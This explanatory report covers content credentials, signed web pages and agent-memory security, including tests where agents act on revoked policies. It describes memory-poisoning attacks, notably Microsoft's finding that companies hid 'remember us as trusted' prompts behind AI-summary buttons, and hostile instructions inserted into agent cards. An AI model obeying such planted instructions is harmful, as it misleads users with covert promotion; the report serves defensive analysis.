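Camera makers and AI companies already sign files, mostly photos and videos, so that strangers can verify them. They use content credentials, which are signed records of where a file came from and how it has changed. The standard for these credentials comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that started in 2021. According to IPTC, which sets technical standards for the news industry, C2PA's steering committee includes Adobe, the BBC, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Sony. C2PA announced that TikTok joined the committee in July 2026.

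### Making and checking a credential

Suppose a news photographer takes a picture with a camera that supports the C2PA standard. The camera writes several assertions, which are statements about the picture, such as when it was taken and on what device. C2PA's implementation guidance requires one assertion to list actions, such as a camera creating the picture or a program cropping it. Another assertion contains a hash of the picture data. Because the credential is usually stored inside the picture file, the hash excludes the credential's own bytes.

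The camera then hashes each assertion and lists the hashes in a claim, along with the name d of the software that produced it. It signs only the claim:

claim = (H(a₁), …, H(aₙ), d)

σ = Sign(private key, claim)

One signature therefore covers all the assertions a₁ to aₙ and, through the hash in one of them, the picture. The assertions, the claim and the signature together form a manifest. When an editor crops the picture, the editing program adds a new manifest with a hash of the cropped version and names the original as an "ingredient". The old manifest stays in the file, so a reader can follow the history back to the camera. This history is much like the lineage MemLineage keeps for an agent's notes, and it also depends on each program listing what it used.

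The manifest includes a certificate, in which a certificate authority confirms who holds the signing key. A verifier accepts the certificate if it leads back to an authority on a trust list. Version 2.0 of the C2PA specification provided for an official list in January 2024, but for some time the list in use was an unofficial one that the coalition maintained internally (C2PA, 2025). C2PA froze this interim list on 1 January 2026 and asked companies to move to the official one. A verifier needs an up-to-date copy of the trust list, just as a DNSSEC validator needs the current root key. Software that has only the new list may distrust a file that software with the old list accepts.

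Certificates expire, but a newspaper may want its 2026 pictures to be verifiable in 2036. A time-stamping authority therefore signs the current time together with a hash of the camera's signature. If that time falls within the certificate's validity period, a verifier can accept the signature after the certificate expires, so the publisher doesn't have to keep re-signing old files as it would under DNSSEC. A camera without an internet connection can't get a time stamp, so a program may add one later. That time stamp proves only that the signature existed by the later time, which might be days after the photographer took the picture.

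Version 2.3 of the specification, which C2PA (2026) published in January, requires a verifier to make the following checks, among others.

| What the verifier checks | What a failure can mean |
|---|---|
| Signature on the claim | Somebody changed the claim after signing |
| Certificate | The key does not lead to an authority on the trust list |
| Time stamp | Nothing proves that the signer used the key while the certificate was valid |
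| Revocation | The authority has withdrawn the certificate |
| Assertions | Somebody changed a statement about the file |
| Ingredients | The history of an earlier version is missing or broken |
| Content | Somebody changed the picture after signing |

The specification calls a manifest valid if its hashes and signatures match, and trusted if its certificate also chains to the trust list. Anyone can create a certificate in a famous newspaper's name and use it to produce a valid manifest, so an agent that accepted valid manifests without requiring trusted ones would gain almost no protection against impostors.

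Even a picture with a trusted manifest may be misleading. C2PA writes in its 2025 white paper that credentials do not judge whether provenance data is "true", and an older edition of its specification, *Content Credentials*, already included the principle that the standard makes no value judgements about such data. The flood picture could have a perfect credential and show a film set, or appear under a caption that names the wrong town.

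### Plain text and web pages

Agents mostly read text, for which the standard is less mature. A photo file has a place for extra data, but a plain text file does not. C2PA's earlier guidance was to keep the manifest for such files in a separate repository and have the web server point to it. PyPI's *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors* describes three methods from version 2.4 of the specification:

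- In plain text, the manifest becomes a string of invisible characters that survive copying and pasting.
- In structured text, such as program code, it goes into a marked block in a comment or at the head of the file.
- In a web page, it goes into a script element, or the page links to it.

Attackers can use invisible characters, like those that carry the credential, to hide instructions from human readers, so a cautious operator may delete such characters before an agent's model sees a text. If the software deletes them before checking the credential, it turns a signed text into an unsigned one.

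Many sites assemble a new version of a page for each visitor, with changing advertisements and recommendations, so a hash of the whole page would differ from one visit to the next. The publisher would have to sign every version or sign only the article.

In guidance from January 2025, the US Department of Defense called it a misconception that content credentials matter only to photojournalism, and listed text among their uses. The design supports text, but the best-known products sign images and video.

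### Who signs, and what platforms do with it

C2PA (2026) reports that more than 6,000 members and affiliates had live applications of content credentials in February 2026. The figure counts organisations, so a company that signs one kind of test image counts as much as one that signs every picture it publishes. It therefore can't be compared with the 7% of domains that have a secure DNSSEC delegation. For agents, the comparable measure would be the share of retrieved files with a trusted manifest, and a figure for text alone would be even more useful.

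Canon is one of the newer signers, and its system for news organisations was due to reach Europe, the Middle East and Africa in May 2026. According to Canon (2026), the system issues certificates, adds time stamps and checks the history of pictures from the EOS R1 and EOS R5 Mark II cameras. A newspaper that uses it doesn't need to run its own signing system. DNSSEC worked best under a similar arrangement, in which a hosting company signed domains for customers who never had to think about keys.

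AI companies sign for a different reason, to show that a picture or video is synthetic. The Washington Post confirmed that a clip from OpenAI's video generator Sora carried a credential naming Sora and OpenAI, then posted the clip to social media to test the platforms. In its article, which is copied in the AI Incident Database, the newspaper called the voluntary system "effectively useless" if platforms don't implement it.

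Some platforms act on signals of AI origin. The online publication Indicator tested this in March 2026, and IPTC (2026) summarises its results. LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube correctly labelled all images and videos from OpenAI's models. Many other platforms had significant gaps, and Instagram recognised some of the images from Meta's own AI.

Indicator measured the labels that people see, not whether credentials survive an upload. A platform can read a credential, display a label and then delete the credential from the file, or it can keep the credential and display no label. The first case is better for a person and the second for an agent, because an agent can verify a credential but has to trust the platform that a label is accurate.

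The platform tests also don't cover retrieval. A search engine, crawler or agent could check a file's credential before indexing the file or passing it to a model, and could prefer files with valid credentials. The World Privacy Forum's review of C2PA lists search platforms among the early prototypes and products. But a search engine can show a person where an image came from without using that information to choose results. An agent would benefit only if the retrieval software acted on the result of the check.

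### Nikon's withdrawn certificates

On 27 August 2025, Nikon launched a signing service through new software for its Z6III camera, mainly for media organisations and creators who need a high level of trust. It confirmed a fault on 4 September and suspended the service the next day. Nikon did not describe the fault at the time. PetaPixel's *Nikon Suspends C2PA Functionality on the Z6 III Due to Authentication Issue* (2025) reports that it was almost certainly a flaw found by the photographer Adam Horshack, who had shown that the camera could merge a signed and an unsigned picture into one image and sign the result as authentic. heise online's *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication* traces the flaw to the multiple exposure function, which overlays several shots.

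Horshack obtained a valid credential without stealing a key or breaking a signature. The camera had produced the image it signed, so the hash, signature and certificate would all pass verification. But the credential did not disclose that part of the image came from an unsigned source. The camera could have avoided issuing a misleading credential by listing the unsigned picture as an ingredient or by refusing to sign the combined image.

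Nikon emailed the service's registered users about two weeks after the suspension. Nikon Rumors' *Nikon sent out a new notice* (2025) printed the text, and Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed* confirmed that Nikon would revoke every certificate it had issued. A certificate identifies a signer and doesn't distinguish honest pictures from misleading ones, so revocation also affected photographers who had used the service properly.

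Time stamps were little help here because Nikon's fault was present from the first day of the service. A verifier that accepted everything signed before the revocation would have accepted the misleading images too. Time stamps are more useful when a certificate ends because a photographer leaves a news agency, since a verifier can go on trusting the pictures from before that date.

PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) argued that Nikon needed others to complete the repair. The programs that check pictures have to look up the revocation, and Nikon doesn't control most of those programs. DENIC was in a better position after its faulty key change because resolvers regularly fetch fresh data from a registry and so pick up corrected signatures, whereas people don't go back to Nikon for new copies of photos.

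An agent's operator could face the same choice after finding that the agent had signed false notes for a week. If one key covers the whole memory, revoking it also discards years of good notes. With a new key for each week, or a reliable record of each note's sources, the operator could discard far less.

### Signing pages instead of connections

Most web pages arrive over HTTPS, which browsers pushed sites to adopt. An agent that opens https://example.org checks a certificate to confirm that it has reached a server for that domain. The agent and server then agree on secret keys for the session, which they use to encrypt the page and detect changes in transit. Because both sides hold these keys, the agent can't prove to anyone else what the server sent, as with a MAC. When a search company stores a copy of the page and passes it to the agent, HTTPS protects the connection to the search company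 but doesn't show that the copy matches the original.

Signed HTTP Exchanges were an attempt to close this gap. A site signs a request together with its response, so the signature covers both the page and its address. According to web.dev's *Signed Exchanges (SXGs)*, a browser can then verify the page's origin and integrity regardless of which server delivered it. The browser displays the original site's address. Ueno (2019) announced in January of that year, in *Intent to Ship*, that Google's Chrome browser would support the format.

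Sites adopted signed exchanges mostly for speed. Google Search could have a user's browser load a signed page in advance from Google's servers, without revealing the user to the site, so the page opened faster after a click. The benefit was largest for sites that got much of their traffic from Google, and it was available only in browsers that supported the format. Can I use's *Signed HTTP Exchanges (SXG)* shows support in Chrome, Edge and Opera but none in Safari or Firefox as of 2024.

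In October 2025, Cloudflare switched off the feature that produced signed exchanges for its customers. Cloudflare (2026) declared the end of support in June 2026 and said customers should see no change, since the feature had already been off for months. In July, Google Trust Services, Google's certificate authority, announced in *Signed HTTP Exchange issuance ending September 30, 2026* (2026) that it would stop issuing the special certificates the format needs because the standard "was not widely adopted and it is not being evolved".

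Signed exchanges are the closest precedent for signed web pages that agents could check, and their failure to spread is discouraging. Google controlled the most popular search engine, a leading browser and a certificate authority, so it could supply almost everything except the sites' own effort. The comparison is limited because the main attraction of signed exchanges was faster loading, which sites can achieve in other ways. Few sites adopted them to protect against altered copies, which is the benefit an agent's operator might want.

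The format would also have only partly suited agents. Its signatures last at most seven days, which reduces the need for revocation, but an agent can't use them to verify a page saved in a document collection last month.

A newer proposal, Web Bot Auth, applies signatures to requests for web pages instead of to the pages themselves. In *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, Meunier and Major (2026), who work at Cloudflare and Google, describe how a crawler or agent can sign its requests so that a website knows which company's program is visiting. A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, took up the work. In its September 2026 draft, *HTTP Message Signatures for Bots* (IETF, 2026), each request can include the location of the visitor's public keys.

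| Mechanism | Who proves something | What it proves | Does the proof last in a saved copy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| HTTPS | The web server | It controls the domain the visitor asked for | No |
| Signed HTTP Exchange | The website | It published this page | Yes, for up to seven days |
| Web Bot Auth | The crawler or agent | It belongs to a certain operator | No, because it covers only the request |
| Content credential | The signer of the file | It made these statements about this file | Yes, unless somebody removes or breaks it |

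Web Bot Auth lets a site admit crawlers it trusts and turn away impostors. This gives the agent access to more pages, but no information about who wrote them. If a news site lets anyone post comments, an agent that signs its requests will still receive any hostile ones.

Web Bot Auth may nevertheless spread faster than signed pages, because crawler operators who sign their requests are themselves rewarded with admission to sites. A publisher who signs a page does the work mainly for the benefit of its readers, as a domain owner does with DNSSEC.

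### What the law requires in late 2026

Laws in the European Union and California now require AI companies to mark what their systems generate, which will increase the number of files with provenance data. These laws don't require human authors to sign what they write.

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required organisations that use AI to label deepfakes and, with some exceptions, AI-generated text on matters of public interest. It also requires the makers of generative systems to mark their output in a form that machines can detect. Systems already on the market before 2 August had until 2 December to comply with the marking rule, according to the law firm Reed Smith (2026). Fines can reach 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, according to Faegre Drinker (2026), another law firm.

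A voluntary code of practice sets out how companies can comply. The European Commission announced the final text on 10 June (*Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*, 2026), and in July the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, judged it adequate. Companies that sign it can expect more predictable enforcement but no immunity. Slaughter and May (2026) notes that the code distinguishes what signatories will do from what it only encourages or permits.

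The Commission's final guidelines of 20 July exempt several kinds of output from the marking rule, including translations, source code, short outputs and messages between machines. These exemptions would probably cover much of what an agent writes to its own memory or sends to another agent. The labelling duty for deepfakes also doesn't cover those generated before 2 August 2026. An agent therefore can't assume that a person wrote an unmarked text.

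California's AI Transparency Act also took effect on 2 August 2026. California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025) had postponed it from January and added duties for platforms and camera makers. On 30 September 2026, the state enacted SB 1000, which took effect immediately. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) reports that the act now covers every publicly accessible generative AI system in the state, where it previously covered only those with more than a million monthly users. AI-generated images, video and audio, but not text, must contain a hidden disclosure that names the provider and the system.

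| Date | What applies from then |
|---|---|
| 2 December 2026 | EU: older generative AI systems must also mark their output |
| 1 January 2027 | California: large platforms must detect provenance data and not knowingly remove it |
| 2 February 2027 | EU: AI providers must have a compatible way to detect watermarks |
| 1 January 2028 | California: newly produced cameras, phones and voice recorders must offer hidden disclosures and include them by default |

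The January 2027 rule is the most relevant to retrieval because its definition of a large platform includes stand-alone search engines with more than two million monthly users. SB 1000, as published by CalMatters (2026), left these platform duties in place. A search engine will have to detect whether content has provenance data in a widely adopted format and tell users whether digital signatures are available. The law doesn't expressly require it to verify those signatures, rank signed content higher or pass the result to an agent. A platform could comply by showing a notice next to an image, even if an agent using the same search index receives only the text.

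These laws also address a different danger from memory poisoning. They help people recognise AI-generated media, but a poisoned document may have a human author, who had no obligation to mark it. An honest company's AI-written help page may be marked and still be correct. An operator who used AI marks to decide which documents an agent may trust would often exclude the wrong ones.

### Stripping, privacy and the cost of trust

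A credential in a file is easy to lose. A program that shrinks a picture or converts it to another format may drop the manifest accidentally, and an attacker can delete it deliberately. According to TechInformed, C2PA acknowledges that its standard makes changes evident but does not prevent people from removing the data. Its remedy is to combine the manifest with an invisible watermark or a fingerprint, which is a short description of how the content looks or sounds. A verifier can use either to find a copy of the manifest in an online repository.

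This remedy recovers a picture's history but doesn't prove that the picture is unchanged. A fingerprint has to match pictures that differ slightly, or it would fail after every resizing, so it can also match a picture in which someone has changed a detail. To rule that out, the verifier would have to compare the picture with the signed original. The remedy is weaker still for text, because an agent that rewords a page removes most of what a watermark or fingerprint could match.

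California's law requires the hidden disclosure in AI-generated media to be permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove, as far as technically feasible. The law does not name C2PA, and a C2PA manifest alone would hardly meet that standard. Providers therefore have a reason to add watermarks, which can survive copying better than a manifest but can't show that the rest of the file is unchanged.

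Stripping can also protect people. A credential may reveal when, where and with which device somebody took a picture, which could endanger a witness who photographs police violence. The World Privacy Forum's review examines C2PA as a system of identity as well as provenance. To address this risk, C2PA lets later programs redact assertions. Because the signed claim contains only hashes of the assertions, an editor can delete the location and record the deletion in a new manifest, and the original signature on the claim still verifies.

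Redaction doesn't affect copies already in circulation. SB 1000 therefore requires AI providers to warn users, before their verification tools display embedded personal information, that it can't be retracted from those copies. A publisher who signs documents for agents should be equally careful with the names of individual authors, since an agent usually needs to know only which organisation published the document.

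The remaining complaint is that small publishers may not be able to afford signatures that others trust. A publisher needs suitable signing software and a certificate from an authority on the trust list before strangers' software will accept its signature. C2PA's conformance programme tests whether products create, sign and read manifests correctly, and the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Raising the bar for trust* compares it with the programmes that certify Bluetooth and Wi-Fi devices. A camera maker can treat such tests as a normal expense, but a village newspaper or a volunteer who maintains software documentation probably can't, and would have to rely on a larger company's signing service.

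The Content Authenticity Initiative, which promotes the standard, replies in effect that the tests make the signatures worth checking. In *The State of Content Authenticity in 2026*, it argues that an ecosystem earns confidence through verifiable behaviour. The Nikon case supports the argument for testing, since a careless signer damages trust in everybody's credentials. But a test of whether a product follows the specification may miss a camera function that nobody thought of as a way to import pictures.

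A public trust list is necessary only when the signer and the verifier have no existing relationship. A company whose agent reads manuals from 20 suppliers can install those suppliers' certificates as its own trust anchors and refuse manuals that lack a valid signature, so an attacker gains nothing by stripping a signature. This policy is impractical on the open web because very few pages are signed.

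## What agent memory products and security guidance do today

When a newer fact replaces an older one, many agent memory systems keep the old fact and mark it as revoked. The mark protects the agent only if the retrieval software acts on it. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) tests whether it does in five memory systems: Mem0, LangMem, Cognee, Graphiti and Zep. Graphiti and Zep share an engine.

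Eight of their nine scenarios pair a revoked company policy with its replacement. In one, the old policy allows staff to send personal data to outside vendors and the new one forbids it. In the ninth, the old text is an instruction to grant somebody access. The researchers loaded both texts into a store, asked an ordinary question about the subject and gave the retrieved texts to a model, which chose between a safe and an unsafe action. The model did not see the texts' dates or status, because applications normally pass on only the text. They ran each scenario ten times with each of the nine models, so every system went through 810 trials per defence.

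The researchers loaded the policies in two ways. In direct loading, they used each system's own format and, where it allowed this, marked the old policy as revoked. In indirect loading, they supplied plain text in which the new policy contradicted the old one, and the system had to notice this itself. Revocation failed in three ways:

- Cognee, LangMem and Mem0 stored both policies from plain text and never recorded that one was revoked.
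- Zep recorded the revocation in six of the nine scenarios but did not show it to the application, so the application could not filter by it.
- Graphiti recorded the revocation and showed it to the application, but its search returned the revoked policy anyway. Mem0 did the same after the researchers switched off its built-in filter.

After direct loading, Graphiti and the altered Mem0 ranked the revoked policy above its replacement in every scenario. Agents then took the unsafe action in 44.2% of trials on Graphiti and 42.1% on Mem0. Shen and colleagues think the revoked policies ranked higher because their wording was more absolute. The researchers wrote the policies themselves, so other texts might rank differently.

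The claim in the paper's abstract that no system enforces revocation by default is too strong. With its default settings, Mem0 withheld directly loaded policies marked as revoked, and LangMem and Cognee had deleted theirs. None of the five systems handled plain text reliably. In the plain-text trials without a defence, agents took the unsafe action about 45% of the time on Zep, 10% on Graphiti and about 5% on Cognee.

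### Which defences worked

The table combines the results for Graphiti and the altered Mem0 after direct loading.

| Defence | Unsafe actions |
|---|---|
| None | 43.1% |
| Telling the model to disregard superseded facts | 37.2% |
| Checking the chosen action against current policy | 18.1% |
| Filtering out revoked entries at retrieval | 0% |
| The filter and the instruction together | 0% |
| The researchers' guard | 0% |

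Telling the model to disregard old facts helped little because nothing in the two texts showed which was older. The check on actions did better, but the researchers gave it the revoked texts, which it would not have in practice.

The guard is a program between the agent and its memory. It removes entries marked as revoked, then looks for conflicting facts and withholds the older one. The second step can work when the system hasn't recorded a revocation, but on Zep it reduced the rate of unsafe actions from plain text only slightly, from about 45% to 39%. An early version judged age by the order of the search results, so on a store without dates it withheld the current policy and raised the unsafe rate from 0% to 100%.

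Even a perfect filter misses conclusions an agent has already drawn from a revoked policy. In a further test on Graphiti, the researchers saved agents' unsafe decisions as new records. With the filter on, a new agent given a related task still acted unsafely in 71.6% of runs, because the saved decision counted as current. When Graphiti processed the decisions in its usual way, it kept only 22 of 358 as current records, and the new agent acted unsafely in 7.5% of runs. As with poisoned notes, an operator needs a lineage to find these derived records.

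Review by a second agent was a poor safeguard. When one agent had acted unsafely, a reviewing agent with access to the same store made the same choice in 96.3% of runs. Each run appears to have used one model for both agents, which may explain part of the agreement.

### Provenance and expiry

A provenance check accepts a revoked policy because the company wrote it, the memory system saved it, and nobody has changed it since. SMSR's tag would verify, and TMA-NM would give the policy the authority of its trusted source. Shen and colleagues conclude that these systems need to check whether an entry is still valid when the agent reads it.

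A validating DNSSEC resolver rejects a record once its signature has expired, even if nobody has declared the record outdated. This limits how long an outdated record stays valid, but it doesn't withdraw the record early. If a company replaces a signed policy on Monday and the old signature runs until Friday, the old policy still passes the check for four more days. A company that wants a change to take effect at once needs both an end date and a revocation that the retrieval software enforces.

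*Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) sketches a memory entry that would combine these protections, with a signature, an expiry field and a record tracing it to the user's request, the tool that produced the content and the permission to save it. Mem0 already provides part of this. It marks a revoked entry with an expiry date and, by default, checks that date on every read.

### What memory products record about origin

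Memory products differ in how much they record about where an entry came from. *Agent Zero Memory* (2026) compares several of them with the memory system it proposes, so its authors had an incentive to find gaps in the others.

| System | What happens on an update | Record of origin |
|---|---|---|
| MemGPT | It adds to a raw log | The raw log only |
| Mem0 | It overwrites or deletes the old fact | Lost |
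| Mastra | It rewrites its log of observations | None after the rewrite |
| Zep | It marks the old fact as invalid | A link to the source episode |

None of these records is a signature. A link to the source conversation helps an operator investigate a suspicious note, but an intruder who can change the note in the database may be able to change the link too.

These systems also don't always behave as described. Mem0's paper says it deletes contradicted facts, but Shen and colleagues found that when facts were loaded directly, it kept the contradicted one with an expiry marker, and when they came from plain text, it kept both versions unmarked. LangMem's documentation describes a manager that updates or removes outdated memories, but in the tests it did so only in some scenarios. A developer who depends on either behaviour should test it on the installed version.

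A survey by Lin and colleagues compared the published designs of Mem0 and another system, MemOS. Mem0's paper does not specify how to decide who may write to memory or how to undo a bad write. MemOS has version histories, read and write permissions, and a way to restore earlier states. Some of the researchers behind the survey also worked on MemOS, and they say its features still need testing, for example on whether deleting an entry also removes everything derived from it.

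The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) found that memory systems focus on recall, personalisation and efficiency, and offer limited support for tracing where a memory came from. Existing tracing comes mainly from external programs that observe the memory, and their records do not last beyond the session.

Some products rewrite memory continuously. According to *Memory-Orchestrated Semantic System (MOSS)* (2026), the June 2026 version of OpenAI's Dreaming feature builds a profile of the user in the background from past conversations and adds it to every new session. OpenAI could sign this profile to reveal later tampering, but the signature wouldn't show which conversation a sentence came from, or whether the user had said it or pasted it from a stranger's text.

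### Advice from AWS and OWASP

*Secure agent memory and state*, a guide from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, for customers who build agents, describes five levels of maturity. At the lowest, all users share one unprotected memory. The second level adds separate memory for each user or session, encryption of stored data and simple format checks. The third adds stricter content checks and automatic partitioning. AWS gives its own AgentCore Memory product as an example of automatic partitioning.

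Cryptographic checks first appear at level four, where software uses keys from AWS's key management service to verify an HMAC on every memory read. Level four also applies the same validation to everything that enters memory, including tool outputs, messages from other agents and the system's summaries of its own entries. AWS lists the HMAC separately from AgentCore Memory, which suggests customers have to set it up themselves.

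Adding the HMAC this late makes sense for most operators. It protects against someone who gets into the database without the key, which good access control already makes difficult. Content checks and separate memories also limit what an ordinary user can plant. An operator whose database is open to several other programs should add the HMAC sooner, and checking an entry takes so little time that speed is no reason to wait.

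OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of software risks, includes memory and context poisoning as ASI06 in its Top 10 for Agentic Applications. The security company Aikido summarises the recommended defences as separating memories, filtering content before storing it, tracking provenance and letting suspicious entries expire. Auth0, which sells login software, describes the next item, ASI07, as communication between agents without proper authentication or integrity. Signatures and MACs address that risk directly.

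Expiring suspicious entries works only if somebody suspects them, which is unlikely when a false note reads like an ordinary fact. PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI06* lists a variant closer to DNSSEC, in which unverified entries lose weight over time. This reduces the influence of false notes even if they look harmless, but it does the same to true notes that nobody has had a reason to confirm.

OWASP also released the open-source Agent Memory Guard on 1 June 2026 as the reference implementation for ASI06, according to Kiteworks' *AI Agents Are Being Hijacked Through Their Own Memory*.

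### Recommendations planted through the user's own session

In February 2026, Microsoft reported that ordinary companies were trying to plant recommendations in people's AI assistants. Over 60 days, its researchers examined AI-related links in email traffic and found 50 distinct attempts from 31 companies, in fields including finance, health and law. Many of the links were behind website buttons that offered an AI summary of a page. A click opened the visitor's assistant with a prefilled prompt that asked for the summary and told the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source.

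All the senders were real businesses. Free tools let a website owner add such a button without special skills. One attempt promoted a domain easily confused with a well-known site, and another came from a security company. Microsoft also warns that trust in a site may extend to its comment sections, where anyone can write.

The figures count attempts, not altered memories. Success varied between assistants and over time, and Microsoft could no longer reproduce several behaviours that others had reported. The sample consisted of links from email, so it can't show how common the practice is across the web. Still, the report is evidence that memory poisoning is no longer confined to research and has become a form of marketing.

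A signature on the stored note would not have helped, because the assistant wrote the note itself and nobody altered it afterwards. The request came through the user's own logged-in session, so a browser that signed every request would have signed this one too. A signature from the company would only have confirmed that a real business wanted to be recommended.

A more precise record of origin could help. The assistant's software can detect whether the user typed a request or it arrived ready-made in a link. It could ask the user before saving anything from a ready-made request. TMA-NM would also need this distinction, because a monitor that treated everything in the user's session as the user's words would give the planted note full authority. If the software also stored the link's web address with the note and protected both with a MAC, an operator could later find every note that came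 from that address.

Microsoft's protections include filters for known attack patterns and a separation between the user's instructions and outside content. That separation is hard to apply when outside content arrives as an instruction from the user. Microsoft 365 Copilot also lets people view their saved memories and delete individual entries. This manual form of revocation depends on people checking a list that most have no reason to open.

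### Signed agent cards

The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) gives developers a standard way to sign an agent's description. Each agent publishes an agent card, a file that states what the agent can do, where to reach it and how to log in. Google launched A2A in April 2025 and later gave it to the Linux Foundation, and version 1.0 added signed cards in March 2026, according to the Agentic AI Foundation.

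Changing the spacing or the order of fields in a file would break a signature even if the data stayed the same. The signer therefore puts the card into a standard form before signing it, and the verifier does the same before checking the signature. The signature also identifies the key and may include a web address for downloading it. A client that accepts any key from the address in the card gains little protection, because an impostor can supply a matching key and address.

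The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* describes signed cards as a way to verify identity. Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, writes that signing protects the card's integrity but does not establish identity, so the client still has to decide whether it trusts the organisation behind the key. His description is more accurate for a client with no trust anchor for that organisation.

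Signing is optional, and the protocol recommends that clients verify a signature if the card has one, as *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) explains. If a client follows only this advice, an attacker can bypass the check by removing the signature. In the agent framework AG2, signing and verification are both off by default, but once a developer turns verification on, the client refuses unsigned cards, according to AG2's *Card Signing* documentation.

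AG2 leaves key management to the developer. To replace a key, the operator signs the card with both the old and the new key for a while, so clients that trust either key can still verify it. The signature fields in AG2's documentation don't include an expiry date. Unless the client limits a card's age in some other way, an old card that lists an abandoned address will verify for as long as the client trusts the key.

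Few public agents use cards. *We Have All the Cards* (2026) probed 36.1 million internet domains and found 310 cards. The scan could not count agents that companies use only internally, so it is weak evidence of A2A's total use. The paper also proposes SECCARD, a program that inspects a card's content before an agent acts on it. When the researchers inserted attacks into real cards, SECCARD's best version caught 97.0% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 1.7% of harmless cards. SECCARD could therefore catch a correctly signed card that contains false claims about the agent's abilities.

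### Agent records in the DNS

Several proposals from 2026 would let organisations list their agents in the DNS. *DNS for AI Discovery* (Mozley, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes DNS-AID, which uses existing record types to give an agent's address, protocol and card location. Under their May draft, owners should sign these records with DNSSEC, and must do so if they also publish a record that identifies the server's certificate.

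DNS-AID could make it harder to strip the signature from a card. The DNS record can include a hash of the card, and a client has to refuse a card that doesn't match it. If the domain uses DNSSEC and the client validates the record, an attacker can't remove or replace the hash unnoticed, even if the card has no signature.

Verisign, which runs .com, has a stricter proposal. *DNS-Based Agent Naming (DAN)* (Seethiraju, Thakar and colleagues, 2026) defines two new record types, one for connecting to an agent and one for listing a domain's agents. Clients must validate both with DNSSEC and must not use records that fail.

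Most owners would have to set up DNSSEC before they could publish agents under DAN. This rule could give companies a reason to sign if they want other agents to find theirs. It would also make mistakes more harmful, because an expired signature would make those agents unreachable. DNS-AID has fewer requirements and could spread faster, but without DNSSEC its records have no protection against forgery.

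The IETF approved a working group on finding agents on 22 October 2026. Under its charter, the IETF's *Discovery of Agents With Names* (2026), the group will consider building on the DNS and must protect the integrity of the information clients receive. It will not decide how clients should judge whether an agent is trustworthy. Mozley and colleagues accept the same limit and warn that authentic records may lead to a malicious agent or to a card with hostile instructions.

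DNS records have expiry dates, which agent memories usually lack, but an agent can lose the date when it copies a record into memory. Mozley and colleagues expect clients to keep the connection details of agents they have found, possibly as a learned skill. If an agent saves a validated address as an ordinary note, the note will remain after the DNS record and its signature have expired, and a later memory search may return an address that the owner has abandoned. An operator can avoid this by having the agent remember only the other agent's name and look up its address each time.

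## Other signing systems compared with DNSSEC

DNSSEC may be an unusually discouraging precedent. Browsers load nearly all pages over connections protected by certificates, and signed records cover most internet routes. By comparison, only about 7% of domains have a complete DNSSEC chain. Signing systems for email and software have had more mixed results.

| System | Who pays | Who benefits | Who checks | If the check fails |
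|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web certificates | Sponsors of a free authority, or site owners | The site and its visitors | Every browser | The browser shows a full-page warning |
| Signed routes | Address holders and registries | The address holder and anyone sending it traffic | Networks that choose to filter | The network drops the route |
| Signed email | Senders | Recipients, and domains that others would impersonate | Mail providers | The message goes to spam or bounces |
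| Signed software | Registries, their sponsors and package maintainers | People who install packages | Mostly those who switch checking on | A strict installer stops, and others continue |
| DNSSEC | Domain owners and their providers | Visitors with validating resolvers | About a third of users' resolvers | The name becomes unreachable |

### Web certificates

In 2015, Chrome loaded 30% to 45% of pages over HTTPS. By about 2020 the share was 95% to 99%, and it has hardly changed since, according to Thompson, Acer and colleagues (2025), in *HTTPS by default*.

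Let's Encrypt, which issued its first trusted certificate in September 2015, made this much easier. A program on the web server proves that it controls the domain, then fetches and renews the certificate without the owner's help. Internet Security Research Group (2025), the non-profit that runs Let's Encrypt, reports that the service often issued ten million certificates a day by late 2025. W3Techs' *Comparison of the usage statistics of Let's Encrypt for websites* (2026) puts its share at 60.7% of all websites in January. Sponsors and donors pay for the service. One early sponsor, the established authority IdenTrust, also vouched for Let's Encrypt's certificates, so most browsers accepted them from the start.

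A site that adopted HTTPS in 2015 protected its visitors the same day, because their browsers already checked certificates. In the earlier formula for a domain owner's gain, v is the share of visitors whose software checks signatures. It was close to 1 for HTTPS from the beginning, but is still only about 0.36 for DNSSEC. Let's Encrypt also removed most of the cost of adopting HTTPS.

Browser makers increased the pressure on sites still without HTTPS in stages. Chrome first labelled their pages "Not Secure". In October 2026 it began asking all users for permission before connecting to a public site without HTTPS. *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections* (DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues, 2026) explains that users can overlook the label, which appears only after the connection has exposed their data. By 2026 few such sites were left, and in Chrome's trial the median user saw fewer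 than one warning a week. In 2015 the same rule would have interrupted people constantly, and many would probably have learned to click through the warnings.

The main weakness of web certificates is that any authority a browser trusts can normally issue a certificate for any domain. APNIC's *Ten years of Let's Encrypt* (2026) recalls the DigiNotar case, in which people obtained certificates for domains they had no connection to and could intercept traffic to services such as Gmail. DNSSEC is stricter, because only the zones above a domain can certify its key. The web relies instead on Certificate Transparency, a set of public logs in which domain owners can look for certificates they never requested. Chrome requires it for publicly trusted certificates (Santos-Grueiro, *A Difference Without a Distinction*, 2026). The logs expose a wrongly issued certificate but do not prevent its use before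 it is discovered.

Santos-Grueiro also describes HPKP, an abandoned remedy that let a site tell browsers which keys to accept on later visits. Few sites used it, and those that did often used it incorrectly. A site that changed its key could lock out its visitors. Chrome removed support for HPKP. An agent that remembered each publisher's first key and refused any other would similarly reject content from a publisher that changed its key.

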